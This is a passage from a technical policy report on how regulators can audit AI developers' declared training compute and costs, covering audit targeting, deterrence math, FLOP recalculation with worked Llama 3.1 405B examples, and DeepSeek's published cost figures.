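However, an audit helps only if correcting the compute figure would change something else, for example by bringing the model under safety duties. A better estimate of an audit's value multiplies three numbers: the chance that the declaration is false, the chance that the audit would detect this, and the loss that a correction would prevent.

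If one of the largest declarations has a 10% chance of being false, correcting it might still prevent only $1 million of expected loss, because the developer already has the duties. If an audit finds 80% of false figures, auditing this declaration is worth $80,000. The declaration for a small biological model might have only a 2% chance of being false, but correcting it might prevent $50 million of expected loss. Auditing it is worth $800,000, ten times as much, although the run used a hundredth of the compute.

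All these inputs are guesses. A regulator that ranks declarations by compute is also guessing, because it assumes that every declaration is equally likely to be false and that the loss from a false one is proportional to its size. Harm scores have the further weakness that they depend partly on how developers describe their models.

### When lying does not pay

Audits can also prevent false declarations by making them a bad bet. A developer that cares only about money will declare honestly if

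p × d × F > G,

where p is the probability of an audit, d is the chance that an audit finds the falsehood, F is the penalty and G is the gain from lying. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, which Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, adapt to auditors facing people who respond to their strategy.

If the regulator audits five of the 20 small runs at random, p is 0.25. With d = 0.8, a developer that lies has a 20% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed five times the gain to deter lying. Deterring a lie that saves $2 million in safety work requires a penalty above $10 million. A fine of $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, would deter only lies worth less than $200,000.

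This version of the condition assumes the developer keeps its gain after detection. If it also has to do the safety work it avoided, the penalty need only exceed four times the gain. The developer may also lose customers or investors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a loss of this general kind to the fine, so a company complies if compliance costs less than the detection probability times the sum of the two.

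A large fine has little effect on a company that can't pay it. If a lie is worth $1 million to a start-up with $3 million left, a $10 million fine can cost it at most $3 million. The regulator would then have to audit nine of the 20 small runs to make lying unprofitable, compared with five for a richer company. Personal liability for executives, or a ban on releasing the model, might deter the start-up more cheaply.

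### How much a random sample can find

If k declarations are false and a regulator samples a fraction f of all declarations, the chance that the sample contains at least one false declaration is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. This k is not the measurement error used to set the guard band.

With five audits among 20 small runs, f is 0.25. If three of the 20 declarations are false, the formula gives a 58% chance of auditing at least one of them. The exact figure is 60%, because the regulator never draws the same declaration twice. Audits miss some falsehoods, so f should be multiplied by d, which reduces the chance of finding at least one to about 50%.

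| False declarations among the 20 | Chance that five audits include one | Approximate chance of finding one if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 49% |
| 5 | 81% | 67% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% |

A small sample is therefore good at revealing widespread lying but poor at finding a single liar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes sampling for the first purpose. Auditors would select pieces of research at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain them. One failure would pause the affected work, while a pattern of failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything. Similarly, a compute regulator that found a false figure among the first five small runs could audit the other 15.

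Repeated sampling raises the chance of finding a deficiency. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the deficiencies in those it inspects. The chance of finding a particular deficiency is 32% in one year and 69% over three. If the auditor inspected five controls a year instead of eight, the figures would be 20% and 49%.

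This calculation is less reliable for compute. A training run happens once, so the regulator would have to keep old declarations in the draw and require developers to preserve their logs. The audits also have to be independent of one another. If an auditor missed a false figure because the developer had forged its chip records, another audit using the same records would probably miss it too.

The same source concludes that better detection and targeting matter more than additional auditors. In the formula, doubling d has the same effect as doubling the number of audits, so this conclusion depends on automated checks being cheap. A regulator whose audits find only 20% of false figures should improve its audits first, but one whose audits already find 80% can increase detections by at most a quarter that way and would do better to hire more auditors.

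### Choosing which declarations to audit

Financial auditors often sample in proportion to size, so that every dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection. A $100,000 invoice is then ten times as likely to be selected as a $10,000 one. This method suits cases where the auditor is mainly concerned about inflated figures, because inflating an item makes it more likely to be selected.

Understating compute has the opposite effect. If the regulator in the example can do ten audits and uses this method, the three largest runs are certain to be audited. Each medium run has an 84% chance and each small run about 6%. A developer that declares 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 3 × 10^25 therefore avoids most of the risk of an audit.

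The next table compares six ways to use the ten audits, assuming d = 0.8. The last column applies to the 17 small models with low harm scores. The coverage figures are averages where chance affects the selection.

| Which declarations get the ten audits | Compute covered | Harm points covered | Penalty needed to deter a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten largest | 95% | 43% | No penalty is enough |
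| Ten at random | 33% | 33% | 3.75 times the gain |
| In proportion to declared size | 92% | 43% | 22 times the gain |
| The three largest, two random medium runs and five random small ones | 79% | 42% | 5 times the gain |
| The ten with the highest harm scores | 85% | 79% | No penalty is enough |
| The six with the highest harm scores, then four at random | 76% | 72% | 7.5 times the gain |

The last option looks best if penalties are high enough. It covers most of the compute and possible harm, and no developer can be sure of avoiding an audit. If penalties are low, the regulator needs more random audits among the small runs and has to accept less coverage elsewhere.

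The two options with no workable penalty show why a published line with no checks below it encourages false declarations. Below the line, the chance of an audit, p, is zero, so p × d × F is zero however large the fine, and a developer that falsely declares a figure just under the line risks nothing. Even a small chance of an audit below the line would create some risk.

The regulator can also look for an unusual number of declarations just below the audit threshold. If it expects four between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP and receives 11, it should move some random audits to that range. A developer can lawfully plan a smaller run to avoid an audit, so the cluster doesn't prove that anyone lied.

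Developers may also split a large run into smaller ones. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* and are fairly optimistic about detecting it. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. This would reveal gradual growth towards a threshold, but not a run split between cloud companies.

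### Audits prompted by warning signs

A regulator can save effort by auditing the declarations that look suspicious. A declaration may look suspicious because the model performs much better than its declared compute would suggest, or because the company told investors that it used more chips than it told the regulator. But these warning signs produce many false alarms when few developers lie.

Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training among other computing work with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. If a similar tool correctly classified 95% of both honest and dishonest cloud customers, and 10 of 1,000 customers were hiding a training run, it would flag nine or ten of them along with about 50 honest ones, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. Ansari found no published study that measured the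 rate of false alarms for detection based on power consumption.

Extra monitoring can overwhelm investigators. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a company that can respond to detection by changing its misconduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring creates more cases without reducing harm. A developer could create this problem for a compute regulator by moving its training to another cloud company after each inquiry. When human reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

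A regulator that audits only declarations with warning signs also can't tell which false figures the signs miss. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) includes hidden random reviews of work that an auditor has not flagged, to catch missed errors. For compute, the regulator could reserve a few audits each year for declarations with no warning signs. If these audits found false figures as often as audits of suspicious declarations did, the regulator would know that the signs were not helping it find them.

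### What inspection games add

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector whose checks are costly and a party that may break the rules. Whether higher penalties reduce lying in such a game depends on whether the inspector commits to an audit rate in advance.

Suppose an audit costs the regulator $200,000, catching a false declaration is worth $5 million to it, and d is 0.8. If the regulator decides case by case, audits pay for themselves only when more than 5% of developers lie. Below that rate it audits less, lying becomes attractive again, and the share of developers who lie settles at 5%. Doubling the penalty from five to ten times the gain from lying halves the audit rate needed to discourage lying, from 25% to 12.5%, but the share who lie stays at 5%.

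*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* calls this result the "paradox of penalties" and notes that researchers have disputed how well it holds in games with repeated rounds or more players. A regulator can avoid the paradox by committing to an audit rate and keeping it even when audits rarely find anything. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2023) also models the regulator as moving first and AI companies as responding, an arrangement called a Stackelberg game.

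Blocki and colleagues likewise have the auditor commit to a policy first, and argue that the policy should work even when everyone knows it. A compute regulator could therefore publish the audit rate for each group of declarations, as long as it kept secret which declarations it would audit. They also assume that punishment harms the auditor. In their example of a hospital that audits access to patient records, heavy fines can make staff fearful and less productive. Heavy fines for wrong compute figures might similarly discourage developers from correcting honest mistakes.

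*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how an auditor should divide checks among different kinds of report, with welfare claims as the main example. The audit rate for each kind should rise with the gain from faking it and fall with the penalty. If a false declaration below one threshold saves $2 million, one below another threshold saves $500,000, and the penalty for either is $10 million, the break-even audit rates are 20% and 5%. The size of a training run affects these rates only if it changes the gain from lying.

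A small change in the audit rate can have a large effect on how many people lie. In one example, a false report gains 1 unit and the penalty is 4. Everyone who can gain by lying does so if the audit rate is below 25%, and everyone is truthful if it is above 25%. This sharp change assumes that people know the rate, care only about expected gains, and cannot fool an auditor. Real developers differ in how they judge risk, so the change would probably be more gradual.

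Das and colleagues also find that when the audit budget is too small, everyone may lie at once. In the example with 30 declarations, suppose the penalty is six times the gain from lying, d = 0.8, and five audits are spread over the declarations of small runs. If only the 20 developers with small runs declare them as small, the expected penalty is 1.2 times the gain, so lying is unprofitable. If the ten larger developers also claim to be small, the same five audits are spread over 30 declarations and the expected penalty falls to 0.8 times the gain. Each larger developer can then profit by lying because the others do. Seven audits would prevent this, as would a rule that the number of audits must grow with the number of small-run declarations.

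Sometimes auditing may not be worthwhile. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models inspections of whether companies have made an AI model forget particular data. It finds that the auditor should do no inspections when violations are very hard to detect, more as detection becomes easier, and then fewer once violations are easy to detect. A compute regulator that can see only developers' own spreadsheets may therefore do better to spend its budget on getting cloud records first. But if it announced that it had stopped auditing, developers would have no reason to fear detection in the meantime.

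RAND, a research organisation, applies game theory directly to training compute in *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance*. According to Ansari, RAND suggests recognising AI work by the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. RAND also notes that identity checks on cloud customers depend on information about who they are and what they intend, not on a compute threshold. Both methods could provide warning signs below a published threshold if cloud companies collect and share the information.

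### The burden on honest developers

Most audits will probably examine honest declarations, so developers that did nothing wrong will bear most of the cost. If a full audit takes 16 person-weeks and a specialist costs $10,000 a week, the fee is $160,000. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that is about 0.1% of the computing cost of a 2 × 10^26 FLOP run but 11% for a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. RAND lists proportionality among the principles that help compliance systems for AI security win acceptance. A levy on large runs could make the burden more proportionate by funding audits of small ones.

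Shorter audits would also reduce the burden. Five full audits take 80 person-weeks, enough for four person-weeks on each of the 20 small declarations. The shorter audits would deter lying better than the five full audits if they found more than 20% of false figures, because every developer would face one. They would probably catch careless lies and honest mistakes but miss a well-prepared forgery, so the regulator should keep some full audits in reserve.

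The delay caused by an audit can hurt a developer more than the fee. Bodkin and colleagues note that Brundage and colleagues' scheme for auditing AI companies calls for engagements lasting months at all but the lowest of its four levels. Those audits also cover safety and security, so a compute check should be quicker. A release usually doesn't have to wait for the check, since a developer can still expect a penalty if a later audit finds a false declaration. Waiting makes more sense when a developer plans to publish the parameters of a potentially dangerous model, because a later fine can't undo their release.

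An audit also exposes trade secrets, and the most efficient developers have the most to lose. The regulator can let developers keep the records on their own premises, as Illinois does, and temporarily bar auditors from working for a developer's competitors.

Audits can also produce false accusations, and an accusation alone is weaker evidence when fewer declarations are false. If audits wrongly report a falsehood in 5% of honest declarations, and three of the 20 small declarations are false, about a quarter of the accusations from five random audits will be mistaken. If only one declaration is false, more than half will be.

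False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest developers can be penalized too. If e is the chance that an audit wrongly accuses an honest developer, the condition becomes p × (d − e) × F > G. With e = 0.05, the penalty in the original example must exceed 5.3 times the gain instead of five. Before the regulator imposes a fine, a second examiner should therefore repeat the calculation, and the developer should have a chance to explain the difference.

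## Recalculating a declared compute figure

An audit can begin with a desk review, in which the checker uses the developer's own inputs to recalculate the declared total in two ways. One calculation uses the model's size and training data, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran. Electricity use and test results offer rougher checks. None of this requires access to the developer's hardware.

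### Estimating from the model and its data

A dense language model uses all its parameters for every token. For such a model, the usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, because the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes four. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) explains that this pass involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. Updating the parameters adds very little, because developers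 usually make one update for a large batch of tokens.

D has to include repeated data. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model with 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. A checker who used the size of the dataset would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

The checker should also ask how the developer counted operations. Some software treats a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI found that profilers, programs that count a model's operations automatically, can be very inaccurate.

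The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. The ratio of this omitted work to the work the formula counts is roughly the text length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 with a width of 16,384, the ratio is about 4% for texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% for texts of 131,072. Meta used the longer texts for only about 5% of the training, so a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more than the simple formula.

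The Commission's guidelines allow the simple formula if a model has far more parameters than one-twelfth of its text length. Almost every language model passes that test, since even for a text length of 131,072 tokens, one-twelfth is only about 11,000. The guidelines probably should have used the model's width instead of its parameter count.

### Estimating from the chips

The hardware formula is

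C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak rate that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, while Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% for large runs. Public evidence for these ranges is limited. Epoch AI's study of what drives the growth of training compute had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

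The compute estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. In one example, the Commission estimates that a model trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at 50% utilisation would use about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the estimate would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

A checker also has to make sure everyone means the same thing by "utilisation". Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% even when the chip works at a fraction of its peak rate. If the number of chips changed during training, the checker should calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

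Researchers disagree about which formula is better. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it has the details, because hardware estimates usually require a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it reveals less about a model's design. A checker with both sets of inputs doesn't need to guess utilisation, because they can estimate the total from the model's details and then calculate what utilisation the chip-hours imply.

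### A worked example with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published almost everything a checker would need to do this for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and a pre-training total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The first formula confirms the total:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page that reproduces Meta's summary of the whole model family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format Meta used, so the most the chips could have done is

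(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilisation of 35%, which is within both of the usual ranges.

Meta reports a utilisation of 38% to 43% for the main stages of pre-training. If the chips had run at 41% for all the recorded hours, they would have performed about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 18% more than Meta declared. Some of this gap comes from attention, which the more detailed total of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP includes. That total implies a utilisation of 37%. Chip failures explain little of the gap, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%, even though one occurred every three hours. The recorded hours may also include idle time or post-training. A gap of this size justifies, at most, asking the developer about it.

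Suppose Meta had declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, with the same chip-hours. The implied utilisation would be 8%. Even at 20%, the bottom of the wider range, those chip-hours would produce 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta would have to explain why it used the equivalent of 16,384 chips for 78 days to do so little training computation.

Low utilisation doesn't prove that a declaration is false, as Meta's smaller models show. The table assumes that Meta trained each of them on 15 trillion tokens, the approximate size of its dataset.

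| Model | Compute from the first formula, or declared (FLOP) | H100-hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.46 million | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, hypothetical false declaration | 9 × 10^24 | 30.84 million | 8% |

The 8B model falls below the usual range, but Meta had no obvious reason to understate the compute of a model so far below the EU threshold. The model's chip hours may include work that the formula leaves out. A developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the 405B model might offer the same explanation. The checker should then ask for logs showing what the chips did in the remaining hours.

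### Sparse models, number formats and reinforcement learning

For a mixture of experts, N should be the number of parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, describes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A checker who used all 400 billion parameters would get 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the EU threshold. A developer could also understate the number of active parameters to lower the result, so the checker should confirm that number from the model's design files.

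A parameter that the developer keeps fixed during a stage of training needs about four operations per token instead of six, because the chip still passes the error back through it but doesn't calculate how to change it.

The number format does not affect the first formula, because every operation counts equally at any precision. It does affect the hardware formula, because halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak rate. If Meta had used an 8-bit format for all its training, the same chip-hours would have had a peak of about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a total of 3.8 × 10^25 would imply 17% utilisation. The checker also has to avoid the "sparsity" rate on Nvidia's data sheets, which is twice the normal rate and applies only when half the parameters in each small group are zero.

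Some developers run several jobs in different formats on the same chips. When the records don't separate these jobs, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak rate of the smallest format. This is a cautious way to find models above a threshold, but it can make an honest developer's declared compute look too low for its hardware.

Reinforcement learning needs an extra term because the model generates many of the tokens itself. If G is the number of tokens it generates and D is the number it learns from, then

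C ≈ (2 × N × G) + (6 × N × D).

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens and learns from 1 trillion of them. Generating the tokens takes 10^24 FLOP and learning takes 6 × 10^23, for a total of 1.6 × 10^24. The ordinary formula would leave out the generation, which is more than 60% of the total.

Some methods also run the training tokens through a fixed copy of the model for comparison. This adds two operations per parameter per token, so learning takes eight instead of six. Other models may score the answers, and the counting rule determines whether the total includes their operations.

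The checker should ask for separate chip-hours for generation and learning. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation when generating text, so one average for the whole process can hide an error in either part.

### Checking against electricity use

If a checker knows how much electricity a training run used and which chips it ran on, it can estimate the chip-hours and put them into the hardware formula. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 1.82 to include the rest of the servers, then by 1.08 to include cooling and other building needs. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the estimate is about 1,380 watts per chip.

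At that rate, Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours would have used about 42 gigawatt-hours. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the same 35% utilisation would have needed 7.2 million chip-hours and about 10 gigawatt-hours. A meter reading of 42 gigawatt-hours would therefore be evidence against the false declaration.

Electricity use gives a less precise estimate than chip-hours, because the checker must assume how much power each chip drew as well as its utilisation. Chips do not always draw their rated power, and a building's meter includes any other work done there. A checker who ignored the power used by servers and cooling would estimate about twice the true number of chip-hours. Del Rey, Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment*, warn that energy estimates for training often rest on unverified assumptions.

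The electricity figure is useful only if it comes from a meter. Microsoft Azure's page gives greenhouse-gas emissions of 8,930 tonnes for the 405B model and 420 tonnes for the 8B model, but Meta calculated both from the chips' rated power and the hours, which is why both work out at about 0.29 kilograms per chip-hour. If the hours were false, the emissions would be false by the same proportion, so they don't provide additional evidence. The EU's documentation rules accept estimated energy use, so a European declaration could have the same problem.

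Power readings taken every few minutes would reveal more than a total. When tens of thousands of chips start, stop or pause together, a data centre's power use can change by tens of megawatts in an instant, according to Meta researchers quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. A checker could compare the timing of such changes with the dates the AI developer declared for its run.

### Checking against measured performance

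A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look. Epoch AI estimates how much compute a model's performance would normally require from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute across models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. The estimate is more reliable when it uses many benchmarks and when the comparison models' algorithms are about as efficient as the new model's.

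The developer's own small experiments may provide a better comparison, since they share the large model's design and data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, along with older models, to predict the 405B model's score on a science test. The final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments, yet the prediction was only slightly too low. A checker could use similar experiments to estimate the score that a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP should have produced.

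However, models can get similar scores even when their training compute differs greatly. The 70B model took about a sixth as much compute as the 405B model, but it scored 46.7% against 51.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 68.0% against 73.8% on a mathematics test. Meta used the larger model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which probably narrowed the gap. A checker couldn't tell from these two tests alone whether the larger model took 9 × 10^24 or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

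The comparison also has to allow for a model's age. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, the model ranked third of the 67 that Epoch AI tracked when it was released, but later fell to 162nd of 240. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match the model after two years with about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A declaration of 9 × 10^24 FLOP for an equally capable model would therefore have been surprising in July 2024 but quite believable in July 2026.

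Better training data, distillation, or test questions leaked into the training data could also explain a high score. Performance is therefore more useful for choosing which declarations to examine than for showing that a declaration is false.

### How large a gap should count

Each method has a different margin of error:

| Method | Main source of error | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Attention, or the wrong number of active parameters | 7% for Llama 3.1 405B, more with long texts |
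| Chips and time, with utilisation assumed | Utilisation anywhere from 20% to 60% | A factor of 3 between the lowest and highest estimates |
| Electricity | Utilisation, plus the power each chip draws | More than a factor of 3 |
| Measured performance | Differences in algorithms, data and distillation | No fixed margin |

A factor of 2, which Erben and colleagues give as the largest difference between the two main methods, is probably too low to be a firm limit. In their comparison of 23 models, the average difference was 1.4 times, plus or minus 0.68, so a gap slightly above 2 would not be extraordinary. For Llama 3.1 8B, a checker who assumed 35% utilisation would get 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP from the chip-hours, 2.5 times the estimate from the model's size. A guard band based on a factor of 2 could therefore be too narrow to cover some honest errors.

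Epoch AI treats even the most reliable estimates in its public database as accurate only to within a factor of 3, with 90% confidence. For less certain estimates, the factor is 10 or 31. Checkers should be able to do better because they can ask developers for missing details.

The next table compares the Commission's 30% tolerance and Erben and colleagues' tenfold test for non-compliance with two limits in between. For each, it shows how much compute a developer could have used while declaring 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the checker's own estimate is correct.

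| Largest gap the checker accepts | Highest true total (FLOP) | Would the false Llama declaration pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Factor of 2 | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Factor of 10 | 9.9 × 10^25 | Yes |

The false Llama declaration is too low by a factor of 4.2, so a checker who relied on the tenfold test would accept it. A tenfold gap is a reasonable point for the regulator to presume something is wrong, but a checker should start asking questions at a much smaller gap. The checker could require a written explanation whenever the estimates differ by more than a factor of 2 or fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Honest developers would sometimes have to provide one, but an explanation takes much less work than a full audit.

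The Commission introduced its 30% tolerance because precise estimates can be difficult, so it presumably didn't mean to let developers choose the most convenient number within that range. It could prevent this by requiring them to declare their best estimate and state the likely error separately.

### False inputs that agree with one another

A developer that makes its false figures consistent can pass all of these calculations. For Llama 3.1 405B, it could declare the correct number of parameters, which anyone can count because the model is open-weight, but claim 3.7 trillion training tokens and 7.2 million chip-hours. The first formula would give 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The chip-hours would imply 35% utilisation, and an electricity estimate based on them would come to the expected 10 gigawatt-hours. Only the model's performance, which is the weakest of the checks, might look odd.

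Smaller lies are even harder to notice. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It declares only 16 trillion tokens, understates its chip-hours by 20% and reports a utilisation of 32% instead of 40%. Both formulas then give 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and none of the inputs looks unusual.

The two formulas can also agree only because they use the same information. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then dividing by the chips' combined peak rate. If the checker puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak rate cancel out, leaving 6 × N × D. The results will match even if the developer used the wrong number of chips in both places. This is another reason to calculate the implied utilisation instead of accepting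 the developer's figure.

More detailed records make a false account harder to prepare. A checker can ask for the logs of individual training steps, the times when the software saved copies of the model, and the records of chip failures. A developer would have to forge all of these consistently, but a determined one could, because it controls every record. The checker needs at least one figure from somebody else to expose the lie. If the cloud company's bill showed 30.84 million chip-hours instead of 7.2 million, the implied utilisation would fall from 35% to 8%.

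## Checking a declared training cost

A cloud company's bill shows how many chip-hours the developer used and what it paid, but the developer could honestly give other figures for what the model cost. A developer that owns its chips has no such bill. The final run may account for less than half of a project's computing, and the developer also has to pay for staff and data.

### Five costs for one project

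Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate costs in several ways. The simplest is the rental cost:

rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour.

A developer that owns its chips instead pays for electricity and loses some of the chips' value:

depreciation ≈ V × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

electricity cost = chip-hours × kilowatts per chip × price per kilowatt-hour.

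V is the value of one chip when training starts, including its share of the servers and networking, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value as better ones appear. At that rate, a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. The kilowatts include cooling and other overheads.

Cottier and colleagues estimate a project's total compute by multiplying the final training run's compute by 1.2 to 4, which covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They also add the cost of research staff, which accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost for the four models they studied. Their total does not include payments for data.

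Suppose a developer's final training run uses 5,000 chips for 2,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. The developer bought the chips a year earlier for $40,000 each, including servers and networking. Each chip draws 1.38 kilowatts, electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and similar chips rent for $2 an hour each. The whole project uses twice as much computing as the final run, and the developer also spends $15 million on staff and $5 million on data.

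| Cost | Calculation | Question it answers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, owned chips | Depreciation + electricity | What did the run cost the chips' owner? | $11.8 million |
| Final run, rented chips | Chip-hours × rental price | What would another company pay to repeat it? | $20 million |
| All computing, owned chips | First row × 2 | What did all the project's computing cost the owner? | $23.5 million |
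| Whole project | Third row + staff + data | What did it cost to develop the model? | $43.5 million |
| Buying the chips | Chips × purchase price | How much capital did the developer need? | $200 million |

The gap between the first and last rows is realistic. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity, but the hardware cost $800 million to buy. They also find that estimates based on rental prices are, on average, about twice those based on depreciation and electricity.

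A company's accounts may contain another figure. If the developer's accountants spread the purchase price evenly over five years, depreciation for the final run is $9.1 million instead of $10.7 million. Over six years, it is $7.6 million. Both calculations leave out the cost of the hours when the chips were idle.

### What DeepSeek's figures include

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. DeepSeek later published a cost of $294,000 for its reasoning model, R1, in *Nature*. It calculated both figures by multiplying its hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the breakdown for R1.

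| Work | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, a version trained only by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

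DeepSeek says it trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so $5.576 million is probably not what it spent. At the hypothetical $40,000 per chip used above, the cluster would have cost about $82 million to buy. DeepSeek also says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation covers only chip-hours, so it leaves out staff costs, including those for the people who checked some of the post-training data.

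The R1 figure covers even less. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, and the $294,000 excludes the roughly $6 million spent on that model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek also reports running preparatory experiments on a smaller model with Nvidia A100 chips, but the cost table doesn't include them.

Adding the cost of training the base model brings R1's cost to about $5.86 million. R1's own training accounts for 5% of the total chip-hours, well below the 20% of compute that Erben and colleagues estimated for its post-training.

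A checker can test some of these numbers against each other. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, which matches the declared 101,000 chip-hours. For R1, it reports a training time of "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". Eighty hours matches the declared 41,000 chip-hours, but four full days would be 49,000. The difference is worth only $16,000, and a checker could find the actual training time in the logs.

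### What outsiders have estimated

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) recalculates V3's training compute as 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which it converts to about 2.5 million chip-hours and $2.9 million. The chip-hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure, but the cost is about half of DeepSeek's because the calculation uses a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

This calculation makes DeepSeek's declared chip-hours plausible but doesn't confirm them, because it relies on the model size and amount of training data that DeepSeek also declared. Outsiders can check the size because DeepSeek published the model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* derives 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters from the model's configuration file. The amount of training data is much harder to check.

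The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports far higher estimates for V3, from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. If those estimates covered the same 2.788 million chip-hours, a cost of $50 million would imply a price of $18 an hour, and $300 million would imply $108. Neither is a plausible rental price for an H800. Either the higher estimates include more than the final run, or DeepSeek understated its hours.

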